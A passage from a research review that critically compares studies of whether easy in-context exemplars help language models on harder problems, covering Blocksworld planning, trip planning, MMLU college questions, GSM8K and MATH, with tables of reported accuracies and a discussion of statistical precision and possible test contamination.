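*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison on travel plans in ordinary English. In one problem, a traveller has 14 days to spend 7 days in Reykjavik, 4 in London and 5 in Bucharest, with each travel day counting for both cities. The traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and the only direct flights are between Reykjavik and London and between London and Bucharest. The only solution is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

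Each problem has 3 to 10 cities and one correct itinerary, and a plan counts as correct only if it matches that itinerary exactly. Adding cities makes this task harder in a different way from adding blocks to a stack, because there is no simple rule for building the itinerary one city at a time, and the number of possible orders, ignoring the constraints, rises from 120 for five cities to more than 3.6 million for ten. Each of the five models that Zheng and colleagues tested solved less than 5 per cent of the ten-city problems.

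Zheng and colleagues compared trip-planning prompts whose five exemplars had either two fewer or two more cities than the test problem. The smaller exemplars usually worked better, but GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better with the larger ones when the test problem had five to eight cities. Zheng and colleagues take the general pattern as a sign that models have trouble using hard demonstrations, but don't explain the exception.

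The hard exemplars were harder than the test problems, so this isn't quite the hard-exemplar condition, in which the two are equally hard. A prompt with trips the same size as the test trips might have beaten both. We can also learn little from the comparison about ten-city trips, because every model scored close to zero on them.

### Exemplars one to five levels away

*NPHardEval* has a finer scale. It includes a test with five exemplars that are up to five levels easier or harder than the question, or at the same level. One task is to sort a list of numbers and find the position of a given number. The other is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one string into another. The scores give more weight to harder questions:

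| Model and task | Zero-shot | Five levels easier | One level easier | Same level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, sorted list | 100% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Claude 2, sorted list | 44.5% | 68.5% | 77.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, edit distance | 31.8% | 41.7% | 51.3% | 56.4% |
| Yi-34b, sorted list | 62.0% | 6.5% | 4.8% | 59.8% |
| Yi-34b, edit distance | 16.6% | 0% | 13.5% | 28.2% |

According to *NPHardEval*, the commercial models learned the skill, because their scores varied little with the difficulty of the exemplars, while open models such as Yi-34b tended to imitate the exemplars. The evidence for learning is mixed. GPT-4 Turbo's steady scores on the sorted-list task aren't evidence of learning, since it got everything right without exemplars. Claude 2 provides better evidence, because easy exemplars raised its score by more than 20 points and worked at least as well as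 exemplars as hard as the problem being solved.

Unreadable answers also weaken the evidence for imitation. On the sorted list, the scoring program couldn't read Yi-34b's answers to 30 per cent of questions with same-level exemplars and 91 per cent with exemplars one level easier. Yi-34b may have solved some of these questions but written the answers in the wrong form. The evidence that easy exemplars hurt is stronger on edit distance, where Yi-34b still did badly with them even though all its answers were readable.

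The sets of questions differ as well. An exemplar can't be five levels easier than a level 3 question, so the scores in that column come only from levels 6 to 10, while same-level exemplars were tested on all ten levels. Harder questions could therefore explain part of GPT-3.5 Turbo's fall from 56.4 to 41.7 per cent.

### Why the results differ

These studies seem to disagree about whether easy exemplars help on harder problems, but they made different comparisons:

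| Study | Easy exemplars | Test problems | Other exemplars tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stechly and colleagues | Stacks of 2 and 3 blocks, with reasoning | Stacks of 3 to 20 blocks | More general prompts and plans without reasoning |
| Bohnet, Nova and colleagues | 1 or 70 plans with 3 to 7 blocks | 8 to 9 blocks | Plans with 8 to 9 blocks |
| Zheng and colleagues | 5 trips with two fewer cities | Trips of up to 10 cities | Trips with two more cities |
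| *NPHardEval* | 5 problems, one to five levels easier | Levels 2 to 10 | Same-level and harder problems |

Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with easy exemplars than with hard ones, but it still got worse as problems grew. With 70 easy exemplars, it solved 46.3 per cent of problems with 3 to 7 blocks and 36.3 per cent of those with 8 to 9. The difficulty gap was also small, since the largest easy exemplars had only one block fewer than the smallest problems in the harder group. Success on that group is no evidence that the model could solve twenty-block problems from three-block exemplars.

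Adding exemplars helps some models more than others. In a separate test, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo solved almost no Blocksworld problems when given one example plan without reasoning, but 43 per cent when given 200. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 35 per cent with one plan and about 48 per cent with 40. GPT-4, which did poorly with a couple of plans without reasoning, might therefore have done better with many more.

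Written reasoning probably makes the biggest difference. With the stacking prompt, reasoning raised GPT-4's score from 8.8 to 59.3 per cent. Hard exemplars did worse than easy ones when the plans had no reasoning, but this may not hold for exemplars that explain each choice. A twenty-block exemplar with reasoning would show the same rule many times, but none of the Blocksworld experiments included one.

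Bohnet, Nova and colleagues report no zero-shot baseline in their comparison of exemplar difficulty, so readers can't calculate Supervision Gap Recovered from it. The comparison does show that the score with hard exemplars, which the ratio uses as its upper bound, isn't always the highest.

### Reasoning models on hundreds of blocks

Reasoning models have since solved far larger Blocksworld problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses 45 generated tasks with up to 477 blocks, some needing more than 1,000 actions. It also uses versions in which random strings replace every name, so that a model can't rely on words like "stack". The models had no tools, and VAL checked every plan.

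| Solver | Tasks solved out of 45 | With random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Best conventional planner | 29 | 29 |

The prompt gave the formal rules of Blocksworld, a checklist of common mistakes, and two solved examples from other planning tasks. The results show that strong models can now solve very large Blocksworld problems without a worked example from Blocksworld. This is therefore not a case of easy-to-hard in-context learning.

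The models' reasoning helps explain why. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often put all the blocks on the table and rebuilt the towers from there, the same general method that earlier researchers had to spell out in their examples. It usually recognized Blocksworld even when the names were random, so it may well have learned the method in training.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) did use an easy example. The prompt gave Gemini 3 Pro the formal rules and one solved problem, which had four blocks and a six-action plan but no reasoning. In one series of tests, the model had to retrieve a growing number of target blocks, each from a different tower of five to eight blocks, and stack them in order. It produced the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100 target blocks, and therefore more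 than 500 blocks in total.

However, these problems can be easier than the number of blocks suggests. In another series, the simplest problem has 50 blocks, but the goal is only to put one block on another. Seven blocks are stacked on the first and three on the second. Moving each of those ten to the table takes two actions, and the final move takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22 actions. The problem has more than twelve times as many blocks as the exemplar, but its plan is less than four times as long. The hard part is finding the ten blocks in a shuffled list of facts about which block is on which.

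Gemini 3 Pro became unreliable on larger problems but did not fail abruptly at a certain size. It found valid plans for about 58 per cent of the problems with one target per tower. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues say that its successful plans were always as short as possible, but they also report optimal plans for only 21 per cent of those problems. These statements are hard to reconcile, so the share of valid plans is the safer figure to use.

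The model used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each action in the shortest plan, and failures were concentrated among the longest outputs. This is consistent with the model working step by step until it reaches a limit on how much it can track. Earlier models behaved similarly on long additions, but at a much smaller scale.

All of these tests used the same kind of one-exemplar prompt, so they don't show what the four-block exemplar contributed. It probably did little more than show how to write the plan, since Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 of the 45 tasks in the study by Corrêa and colleagues without any Blocksworld exemplar. An exemplar might have mattered more when Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues rewrote the puzzle as a set of rules for editing a graph, a form less likely to have appeared in the model's training data. With a four-node exemplar, the model started to fail at around 90 targets and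 failed consistently beyond 150, though it solved some problems with more than 100. Running the graph version without the exemplar would show whether the model needed it.

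## College questions after school-level examples

Some hard problems are larger versions of easy ones, such as a list of twelve words instead of three or a tower of twenty blocks instead of three. Many exam questions are hard instead because they require knowledge the easy ones don't. Third-graders might have to name the instrument that measures temperature, while college physics students might have to work out what happens to the lowest possible energy of an electron in a tiny one-dimensional box when the box becomes half as wide. The energy quadruples because it is inversely proportional to the square of the width, a relationship nobody could work out from questions about thermometers.

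Third-grade exemplars can still show a model that the questions are about science, that exactly one of the four options is right, and that it should pick that one. But they contain no quantum physics, so if they help a model answer the college question, the physics must come from its training.

### The experiment

Hase and colleagues ran the main test of this kind. Their main model was Llama-2-70b, a base model, meaning one trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. They repeated some tests on its 7- and 13-billion-weight versions, a version tuned for chat, and two other open models, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-72B. Besides ARC, StrategyQA and GSM8K, they used high-school and college questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

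The prompts had ten exemplars for ARC and MMLU and eight for StrategyQA and GSM8K, and each score is an average over the five random draws. For ARC and MMLU, each exemplar was a question with its four options and the answer. The model wrote no reasoning, and Hase and colleagues took the option it gave the highest probability as its answer. For StrategyQA and GSM8K, the exemplars included human-written reasoning, and the model wrote its own before answering.

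One college computer science question lists six assignments, beginning with A := B + C and B := A − B, and asks for the shortest time in which unlimited processors could carry them out if each assignment takes one unit. The answer is three units, because the first assignment must come before the next three, which can run together, and the last two need their results. Without exemplars, Llama-2-70b gave the right option a probability of 22.2 per cent and gave the highest probability, 32.3 per cent, to the answer "1". After four high-school computer science exemplars, the right option rose to 27.1 per cent, just ahead of two others at 26.7 and 26.3. The score counts this as a wrong answer turned into a right one, although the model still gave three of the options nearly equal probabilities.

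### Accuracy on the hard questions

The table shows Llama-2-70b's accuracy on the hard questions only. The zero-shot figure for GSM8K follows from the other three in its row.

| Dataset | Easy exemplars | Hard questions (number) | Zero-shot | With easy exemplars | With hard exemplars | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 (1,588) | 83.1% | 89.7% | 89.9% | 97% |
| MMLU | High school | College (603) | 48.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% | 98% |
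| StrategyQA | 1 or 2 facts to combine | 4 or 5 facts (427) | 60.9% | 66.2% | 68.3% | 72% |
| GSM8K | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps (333) | about 6% | 23.7% | 28.2% | 80% |

Hase and colleagues also split ARC by expert rating (1 versus 3) and by Bloom's taxonomy (remembering and understanding versus analysing and evaluating). On both measures, scores with easy and hard examples differed by at most 0.1 points. The Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) ranged from 70 to 100 per cent across all six comparisons, and the difficulty of the examples made almost no difference on ARC and MMLU.

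High-school and college exemplars each raised accuracy on college science questions by about five points, so someone choosing exemplars for such questions can use high-school ones. But the gain was small with either kind, and the model still got nearly half of the college questions wrong.

The evidence that easy and hard exemplars are equally good is also weaker for MMLU than the near-identical scores suggest. The 95 per cent interval for its SGR is plus or minus 59 points, so the true figure could be as low as about 40 per cent. Hase and colleagues describe their results as statistically significant, but they tested whether SGR differs from zero. This is evidence that easy exemplars help, but it doesn't establish whether they help as much as hard ones.

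The result also depends on how difficulty is measured. When Hase and colleagues divided the questions by length, easy exemplars fell further behind hard ones. Short exemplars gave 49.3 per cent on long MMLU questions, against 51.2 per cent with long exemplars. On StrategyQA the figures were 64.2 and 68.8 per cent. The zero-shot score there was 60.7 per cent, so the SGR was only 43 per cent.

Accuracy can also be much lower with easy exemplars than with hard ones even when SGR is 70 per cent. That was the SGR for Llama-2-70b on the StrategyQA questions that smaller models found hardest, where it scored 26.9 per cent zero-shot, 66.6 with easy exemplars and 83.6 with hard ones, a gap of 17 points between easy and hard. The hard exemplars may have had an unfair advantage. If the smaller models tended to answer "no", the questions they got wrong would mostly have the answer "yes", and a prompt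 full of such questions would teach Llama-2-70b to answer "yes". Its zero-shot score, which is far below chance, fits this explanation.

### The weaker result on GSM8K

On GSM8K, accuracy was 4.5 points lower with easy exemplars than with hard ones, a difference of about 15 of the 333 hard problems. Medium exemplars, which have four or five steps, gave 24.7 per cent, hardly better than easy ones. The SGR of 80 per cent looks good mainly because the zero-shot score was so low.

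Hase and colleagues point out that easy and hard exemplars did about equally well across all GSM8K problems, with 45.8 and 45.4 per cent. This doesn't answer the objection, because the average combines opposite results. Easy exemplars did better than hard ones on easy problems, by 68.3 to 62.3 per cent, but worse on hard problems. The model did best when the exemplars were about as long as the problem.

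A mix of easy and hard exemplars may work better than either alone. With eight exemplars drawn at random from all difficulties, the model scored 56.2 per cent on the full range of GSM8K problems, about ten points more than with only easy or only hard exemplars. On the other three datasets, its scores with random exemplars were within about a point of its scores with easy or hard ones. GSM8K is the only one of the four that requires calculating a number over several steps, so the model may gain more there from seeing solutions of different lengths.

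### From third grade to college

To widen the difficulty gap, Hase and colleagues kept the college questions but replaced the high-school examples with eighth-grade and third-grade ARC questions.

| Exemplars | Llama-2-70b | SGR | Mixtral-8x7B | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | – | 48.6% | – |
| Third grade | 51.3% | 57% | 52.8% | 64% |
| Eighth grade | 52.2% | 74% | 53.9% | 80% |
| High school | 53.5% | 98% | 55.3% | 102% |
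| College | 53.6% | 100% | 55.2% | 100% |

Llama-2-70b's SGR fell from 74 per cent with eighth-grade exemplars to 57 per cent with third-grade ones, but the accuracies differ by only 0.9 points, or five or six questions out of 603. With the chat version of Llama-2-70b and with Qwen-72B, third-grade exemplars came within 0.7 points of college ones. Hase and colleagues conclude that performance may begin to decline once the gap in difficulty between exemplars and test questions is large enough.

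The high-school exemplars come from the same collection as the college questions and cover the same five subjects, while the third- and eighth-grade exemplars come from ARC, a collection of school science questions. Part of the drop between high school and eighth grade could therefore come from the change of subject and style rather than difficulty. The comparison between eighth and third grade doesn't have this problem, since both sets come from ARC.

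Even third-grade exemplars produced more than half of the available gain, though they could hardly have taught the model any college chemistry. It is less surprising that the exemplars' level mattered so little if they help by showing the model what kind of answer to give, since a third-grade question can mostly show that too.

### Larger and smaller models

Hase and colleagues also tested three sizes of Llama-2 on the college questions:

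| Weights | Zero-shot | High-school exemplars | College exemplars | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.2% | 35.8% | 35.4% | 110% |
| 13 billion | 38.0% | 39.2% | 39.6% | 75% |
| 70 billion | 48.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% | 98% |

The paper describes SGR as near 100 per cent at every model size. The 13-billion-parameter model is an exception, but only because college exemplars raised its accuracy by just 1.6 points. The accuracies are better evidence, since results with high-school and college exemplars never differed by more than 0.4 points.

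The smallest model had the highest SGR but the lowest accuracy. It solved little more than a third of the questions, while guessing would solve a quarter. Increasing the model's size from 7 to 70 billion weights raised accuracy by about 18 points, and adding exemplars raised it by at most about five. Accuracy therefore depended far more on what the model had learned in training than on the prompt.

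In *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a summary for general readers, Hase (2024) infers that easy data will keep working about as well as hard data as models improve, at least in settings like these. Results from three models of one family on one set of questions are limited evidence for that inference.

### Training on easy questions instead

Hase and colleagues compared prompting with two ways of training on 160 examples, a linear probe and QLoRA. A linear probe is a simple classifier that picks an answer from the model's internal activity without changing the model's weights. QLoRA is a memory-efficient form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

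Results varied more with training than with prompting. On MMLU, SGR was 69 per cent with a linear probe and 74 per cent with QLoRA, compared with 98 per cent for prompting. On StrategyQA, the figures were 61, 69 and 72 per cent, in the same order. On ARC, divided by school grade, both kinds of training gave an SGR above 100 per cent. QLoRA did worst on GSM8K, where it recovered only half of the gap. The probe couldn't be used on GSM8K because the questions have no answer options.

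Training also gave lower accuracy than prompting overall, so easy examples worked best in prompts, which used the fewest examples. On MMLU questions of both levels, ten randomly chosen exemplars in the prompt gave 56.8 per cent, while training on 160 randomly chosen examples gave about 53 per cent with either method.

Hase and colleagues used linear probes to study what happens when hard examples are more expensive or less reliable. When a hard example cost twice as much as an easy one, spending the same budget on easy examples usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions. On MMLU, easy examples also gave higher accuracy when 10 per cent of them had wrong answers and 20 per cent of the hard ones did. For a prompt with ten exemplars, wrong answers matter more than expense, because one bad exemplar is a tenth of the set.

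### Questions the models may have seen

All four datasets were public before the models came out, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule out that the test questions were in the training data. If a model has memorised the answer to a college question, it can answer correctly without generalising from high-school exemplars. The prompt only has to elicit the answer, and an easy exemplar may do that as well as a hard one. Memorisation would then push SGR towards 100 per cent, just as generalisation would.

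Qwen-72B's results on StrategyQA are probably an example. On the hard questions, it scored 55.7 per cent zero-shot, 85.1 with easy exemplars and 84.9 with hard ones. Llama-2-70b and Mixtral-8x7B scored between 62 and 67 per cent with four exemplars. Hase and colleagues conclude that Qwen-72B had apparently trained on StrategyQA questions with written reasoning. It shows the clearest signs of having trained on the test questions, and its SGR of 101 per cent is a perfect score for easy-to-hard generalisation.

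In slides for a talk on the work, Hase and colleagues explain that they didn't test knowledge missing from the training data because they wanted to draw out knowledge the model may already have, not teach it something new. This is a good answer to the objection that the model has already read about the subject, since it must have read some physics to answer the question about the electron. But their explanation doesn't distinguish reading physics from reading the test question with its answer. Hase and colleagues themselves recommend using private questions, or questions collected after the models' training data.

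### Answer options and answer keys

Models do better on multiple-choice tests when they know the format, which exemplars of any level can show them, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with difficulty. Hase and colleagues argue that format can't account for the whole gain, because their control prompt of trivially simple questions didn't help as much as real easy exemplars.

More recent models also seem to gain from exemplars in ways that don't depend on their exact content. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tested models on logic problems after perturbing some or all of the eight exemplars in the prompt. On the easy problems, intact exemplars raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 71.0 to 79.7 per cent, and perturbed ones raised it to 80.1. Three other models showed the same pattern.

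Hase and colleagues suggest that scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where people struggle to judge the answers, may be easier than researchers had thought. They acknowledge, however, that people could reliably answer every hard question in their tests. They cite estimates that experts get 89.8 per cent of MMLU questions right, compared with at most 72 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When people can answer a question reliably, the knowledge it needs is probably in textbooks, and so in the model's training data. The model may lack the knowledge needed to answer an open scientific question, in which case easy examples could not draw it out.

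Hase and colleagues have a fair reply in the slides to the milder complaint that the questions were too easy: "We personally couldn't annotate MMLU". A supervisor could realistically be able to write high-school exemplars but not answer the college questions, and the easy exemplars worked in that situation.

### Newer models and newer questions

No published study appears to have repeated the prompting experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, or with questions written after the models' training. In the closest work, Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned newer models instead of prompting them with examples, and found only limited generalisation across difficulty levels. It is therefore unknown whether the pattern on college questions holds for current models.

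A repeat would need harder questions and would have to separate those that are hard because they require more knowledge from those that require more reasoning. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a benchmark covering 285 graduate disciplines, divides its questions into easy, middle and hard. The easy and middle questions mainly test factual knowledge, while the hard ones depend more on reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did worse than ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro on the easy and middle questions but clearly better on the hard ones. Exemplars that help a model recall facts may do little for questions that depend more on reasoning, as the results on GSM8K already suggest.

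## Easy or hard examples for hard reasoning problems

Someone with solved problems of every difficulty must choose which ones to put in the prompt. The choice made almost no difference on college exam questions, but those examples gave only answers. When examples include worked solutions, a hard one demonstrates more than an easy one, so leaving out the hard ones could lower accuracy. Experiments on grade-school word problems suggest that it does, but the results on competition mathematics are too imprecise to tell.

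### Exemplars with more steps

In *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) proposed using the solved problems with the most steps as exemplars. They counted each line of a solution as one step. On GSM8K, the eight exemplars chosen this way averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 2.8 for eight random ones and 3.4 for the hand-written exemplars from the original chain-of-thought experiments. When a dataset had no written solutions, they usually chose the problems with the longest questions and wrote the solutions themselves.

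They tested two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 (a version of GPT-3) and code-davinci-002 (Codex). Besides GSM8K and StrategyQA, they used two more sets of math word problems (MultiArith and MathQA), questions about dates, and questions that compare penguins. The "other exemplars" in the table are random for the three math datasets and deliberately simple for the rest.

| Dataset | GPT-3, other exemplars | GPT-3, complex exemplars | Codex, other exemplars | Codex, complex exemplars |
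|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.7% | 55.4% | 60.4% | 66.6% |
| MultiArith | 89.5% | 94.2% | 97.3% | 95.8% |
| MathQA | 34.8% | 36.0% | 40.5% | 47.3% |
| StrategyQA | 71.1% | 77.0% | 74.4% | 73.9% |
| Dates | 76.4% | 82.4% | 83.2% | 86.8% |
| Penguins | 61.0% | 79.5% | 69.8% | 80.8% |

Complex exemplars did better in ten of the twelve comparisons. The GSM8K gains of about six points are the most reliable, because that test has 1,300 problems and chance would rarely produce so large a difference. The penguin gains are bigger but less reliable, because that test has only 146 questions.

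The largest gain that Fu and colleagues report is 18 points, for Codex on MathQA, but only 7 of those points came from choosing complex exemplars. The baseline was a set of hand-written exemplars that didn't come from MathQA, and random exemplars from MathQA were already 11 points better. The method also didn't help small models. Flan-T5, with 11 billion weights, scored 21.0 per cent on GSM8K with both random and complex exemplars.

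### Controls for length and number

Eight complex exemplars contain more text and more steps in total than eight simple ones, and either difference could explain the gain. Fu and colleagues therefore compared several prompts on 200 problems from each of two datasets:

| Prompt | GSM8K | MathQA |
|---|---|---|
| Eight exemplars with the most steps | 58.5% | 42.5% |
| More exemplars with fewer steps each, same total number of steps | 51% | 37.5% |
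| Eight exemplars with the most text | 57% | 31% |
| Eight exemplars with as many steps, but shorter ones | 51% | 30.5% |

On GSM8K, a prompt with 24 three-step exemplars scored 7.5 points lower than one with eight nine-step exemplars, although both had 72 steps in total. Fu and colleagues conclude that the number of steps per exemplar matters most, as long as the steps are of moderate length.

Each of these scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the three-problem difference between the complex and longest exemplars on GSM8K is uninformative. The longest exemplars also had more than seven steps each, so they count as complex too. MathQA better separates the effect of text length from that of the number of steps. Its longest exemplars had only four steps each and led to scores 11.5 points lower than the complex ones did, despite containing 50% more text.

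In the last row, exemplars with nine short steps gave no higher GSM8K accuracy than exemplars with three steps, which counts against the idea that step count is what matters. Counting lines is a crude way to measure reasoning, though, and nine lines of 36 characters may contain little more working than three or four full ones.

### Whether the gain reaches the hard problems

An overall score on GSM8K can't show whether hard exemplars help on hard problems. Nine-step exemplars, the longest in the training set, must have been harder than nearly all the test problems, so the score mostly measured how well hard exemplars work on easier problems.

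Fu and colleagues split the results by the number of steps a problem needs but describe the outcome in two incompatible ways. In the main text, they write that complex exemplars only matched simple ones on hard problems and did better on easier ones. In the caption to the GSM8K results, they write that simple exemplars did better on problems of up to three steps and complex exemplars did better on complex problems. The caption is probably right about GSM8K, since Hase and colleagues later found the same pattern on it with Llama-2-70b.

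This work shows that simple exemplars give lower accuracy overall, but it does not clearly show that the drop comes from the hard problems. Sun and colleagues therefore overstate the results when they cite it as evidence that prompting with easy problems often fails to generalise to hard ones.

### Competition problems

Sun and colleagues compared easy and hard exemplars on MATH, using Llemma, an open model specialised in mathematics. Each prompt had four solved problems, from levels 1 to 3 (easy), level 5 (hard) or all levels (mixed). A base version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions in one collection, PRM800K, and ChatGPT wrote those in the other, MetaMath. The table gives accuracy on 500 test problems, with one answer to each:

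| Model and source of solutions | Easy exemplars | Hard exemplars | Mixed exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7b, PRM800K | 14.0% | 12.6% | 12.8% |
| Llemma-7b, MetaMath | 14.2% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| Llemma-34b, PRM800K | 18.2% | 15.8% | 18.6% |
| Llemma-34b, MetaMath | 19.8% | 21.8% | 20.6% |

Easy exemplars did better than hard ones with PRM800K solutions but worse with MetaMath solutions, at both model sizes. Sun and colleagues consider the PRM800K solutions lower in quality. They suggest that a model may learn only the format of the task from such solutions but learn how to solve the problems from better ones, so a gap between easy and hard data appears only with the better solutions.

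The scores are too imprecise to support this. An accuracy of $p$ on 500 problems has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{500}}$$

which is 1.6 points when $p$ is 15 per cent and 1.8 points when it is 20. If we treat two scores as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of more than two points, and the largest difference in any row is 2.8. (All the prompts faced the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison could be more precise, but that requires the individual results.) The averages over the four rows are 16.6 per cent for easy exemplars, 16.7 for hard and 17.1 for mixed.

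The ranking of exemplars also changes with how the model answers. With voting among 256 answers to each problem, Llemma-7b scored 27.0 per cent with hard PRM800K exemplars, 24.4 with easy ones and 20.8 with mixed ones. The gap between hard and mixed is large enough to take seriously, but Llemma-34b scored higher with mixed exemplars (36.0 per cent) than with hard ones (34.2).

The prompts are themselves a weak test of difficulty. Each condition had a single set of four exemplars, so any result may come from those particular problems, and the hard and mixed prompts had two exemplars in common. One of these supposedly hard exemplars asks for the area of a right triangle with two equal sides of $6\sqrt{2}$, which is half the product of the sides, or 36. One of the easy exemplars asks for the whole number $k > 2$ that satisfies

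$$\log_{10}(k-2)! + \log_{10}(k-1)! + 2 = 2\log_{10}k!$$

Few people would call the triangle the harder of the two.

The working for the logarithm problem is also wrong in both collections. The equation reduces to $k^2(k-1) = 100$, so $k$ is 5. The PRM800K solution instead reduces it to $k! = 100$ and gives 5 because 5! is the first factorial above 100. The MetaMath solution reduces it to $k(k-1)(k-2) = 100$ and also gives 5, although $5 \times 4 \times 3$ is 60. Both final answers are correct, so a filter that checks only answers would keep both solutions. A quarter of each easy prompt therefore demonstrated faulty reasoning, which might have lowered the easy scores for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

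It is also unclear how the model produced its answers. Sun and colleagues label these scores "greedy", meaning the model always picks its most probable next token, but they say their prompting experiments used random sampling. If the scores come from sampling, a second run would give somewhat different figures.

Even with precise scores, we couldn't answer the main question, because the 500 problems include easy ones. Hard exemplars could help on the hard problems and hurt on the easy ones without changing the total, as Hase and colleagues found on GSM8K. Sun and colleagues report separate scores for levels 4 and 5 only for models they trained, not for the ones they prompted.

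### Fine-tuning on the same problems

The separate scores for fine-tuned models show little cost from easy data. Sun and colleagues trained Llemma-7b on solutions to problems from different levels:

| Training problems | PRM800K, all levels | PRM800K, levels 4–5 | MetaMath, all levels | MetaMath, levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels | 20.6% | 9.9% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Easy only | 19.8% | 12.2% | 30.0% | 14.9% |
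| Hard only | 18.4% | 13.0% | 30.4% | 15.3% |

Judging from the percentages, about 262 of the test problems are at levels 4 and 5, so the model trained on hard problems solved two more of these than the model trained on easy ones with PRM800K, and one more with MetaMath. Training on all levels gave the best overall score but the worst score on the hard problems, though by only a few problems.

Fine-tuning affected scores far more than the choice of exemplars did. Llemma-7b scored 14.2 per cent with easy MetaMath solutions in its prompt and 30.0 per cent after training on them. Hase and colleagues found that prompting worked better than training on exam questions, but they trained on only 160 examples.

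Llemma-34b reached 52.5 per cent accuracy when the grader that Sun and colleagues trained on easy problems helped choose among 1,024 solutions to each problem. Using the grader's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning raised a fine-tuned Llemma-7b from 28.8 to 34.0 per cent. Most of this gain was on easy problems, since accuracy on levels 4 and 5 rose only from 14.9 to 16.0 per cent, or about three more problems solved.

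### Logic games and clinical notes

Exemplars can also make a model do worse on hard problems than it would without them. Malik (2024), in *Lost in the Logic*, tested models on logic games from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. In a logic game, the solver uses a set of rules to work out what could or must be true. In one game, a publisher must release each of six cookbooks in either the fall or the spring, books M and P can't appear in the same season, and the solver has to find two books that could come out with M in the fall.

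Malik tried prompts with one to five exemplars on 43 two-group questions of this kind, each rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The best prompts raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on level 1 questions from 23.6 per cent to as much as 36.3 per cent. Some of these prompts also lowered its accuracy on level 5 questions to well below the zero-shot score. GPT-4's overall accuracy fell from 47 per cent zero-shot to 38 per cent with the best of four prompts.

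Malik suggests that a rigidly structured example helps a model avoid careless mistakes on easy questions but can keep it from finding the different approach that a hard question needs. There is little evidence for the claim about hard questions. Only about one in ten questions in the full collection is at level 5, so the 43 questions probably include just a few. Malik also did not compare easy examples with hard ones. All the examples were at least moderately difficult, because easy ones had produced what Malik calls "terse incorrect logic" in early trials.

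GPT-3.5 scored 28.4 per cent with five exemplars in one order and 13.5 per cent with the same five in another, when guessing would give 20. This gap is larger than any difference between easy and hard exemplars in the MATH experiment. A study that compares one easy prompt with one hard prompt could easily mistake an effect of order for an effect of difficulty.

The best difficulty may also depend on the model. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedErrBench*, asked models to detect, locate and correct mistakes in clinical notes. On the Chinese notes, they gave three models exemplars that human annotators had rated easy, medium or hard:

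| Model | Exemplars that worked best | Exemplars that worked worst |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | Medium | Hard |
| DeepSeek-V3, correcting errors | Easy | Hard |
| DeepSeek-V3, locating errors | Little difference | Little difference |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Hard | Easy |

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lowest of the three models. Ma and colleagues suggest that the task was harder for it, so it learned more from hard exemplars. With three models this is only a guess, and random variation between prompts could produce a similar pattern. They don't report each prompt's scores on easy and hard notes separately, so the hard exemplars may have helped Gemini mainly on notes that were easier than the exemplars.

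### Why harder exemplars might help

Hard exemplars could help because they resemble the test problems more closely in wording and layout, but layout can't explain the six-point gap between random and complex exemplars in the main GSM8K comparison by Fu and colleagues. Both kinds came from the same training set and had the same layout. Complex exemplars also beat simple ones by 10 to 15.5 points with each of the four step separators they tried. Small changes in format do matter, though. In one of their trials, replacing "Q:" with "Question:" raised accuracy on GSM8K by 4 points, almost as much as the 5.5 points from switching to complex exemplars.

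A hard exemplar may also contain a technique that easy ones lack. This should matter more on MATH, which ranges from geometry to number theory, than on GSM8K, which needs only arithmetic. Yet hard exemplars showed the clearer benefit on GSM8K. Four exemplars, easy or hard, can cover few of the techniques in MATH, so the experiment by Sun and colleagues was a weak test of this explanation.

If technique is what matters, relevant exemplars should work better than difficult ones. Fu and colleagues tried using the training problems most similar to each test question as exemplars. On MathQA, accuracy was 69.5 per cent with similar problems and 42.5 per cent with complex ones, but many of the similar problems were the test question with different numbers. On GSM8K, accuracy was slightly lower with similar problems (56.0 per cent) than with complex ones (58.5 per cent).

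In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) had the model write its own relevant examples before solving the problem. One problem was to find the probability that both pilots get fish when a crew of six receives three fish meals and three steak meals at random. GPT-3.5 first wrote and solved three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles without putting them back, then used the same method to get 3/6 × 2/5, or 1/5. This approach beat both zero-shot and ordinary chain-of-thought prompting by about 4 points on average.

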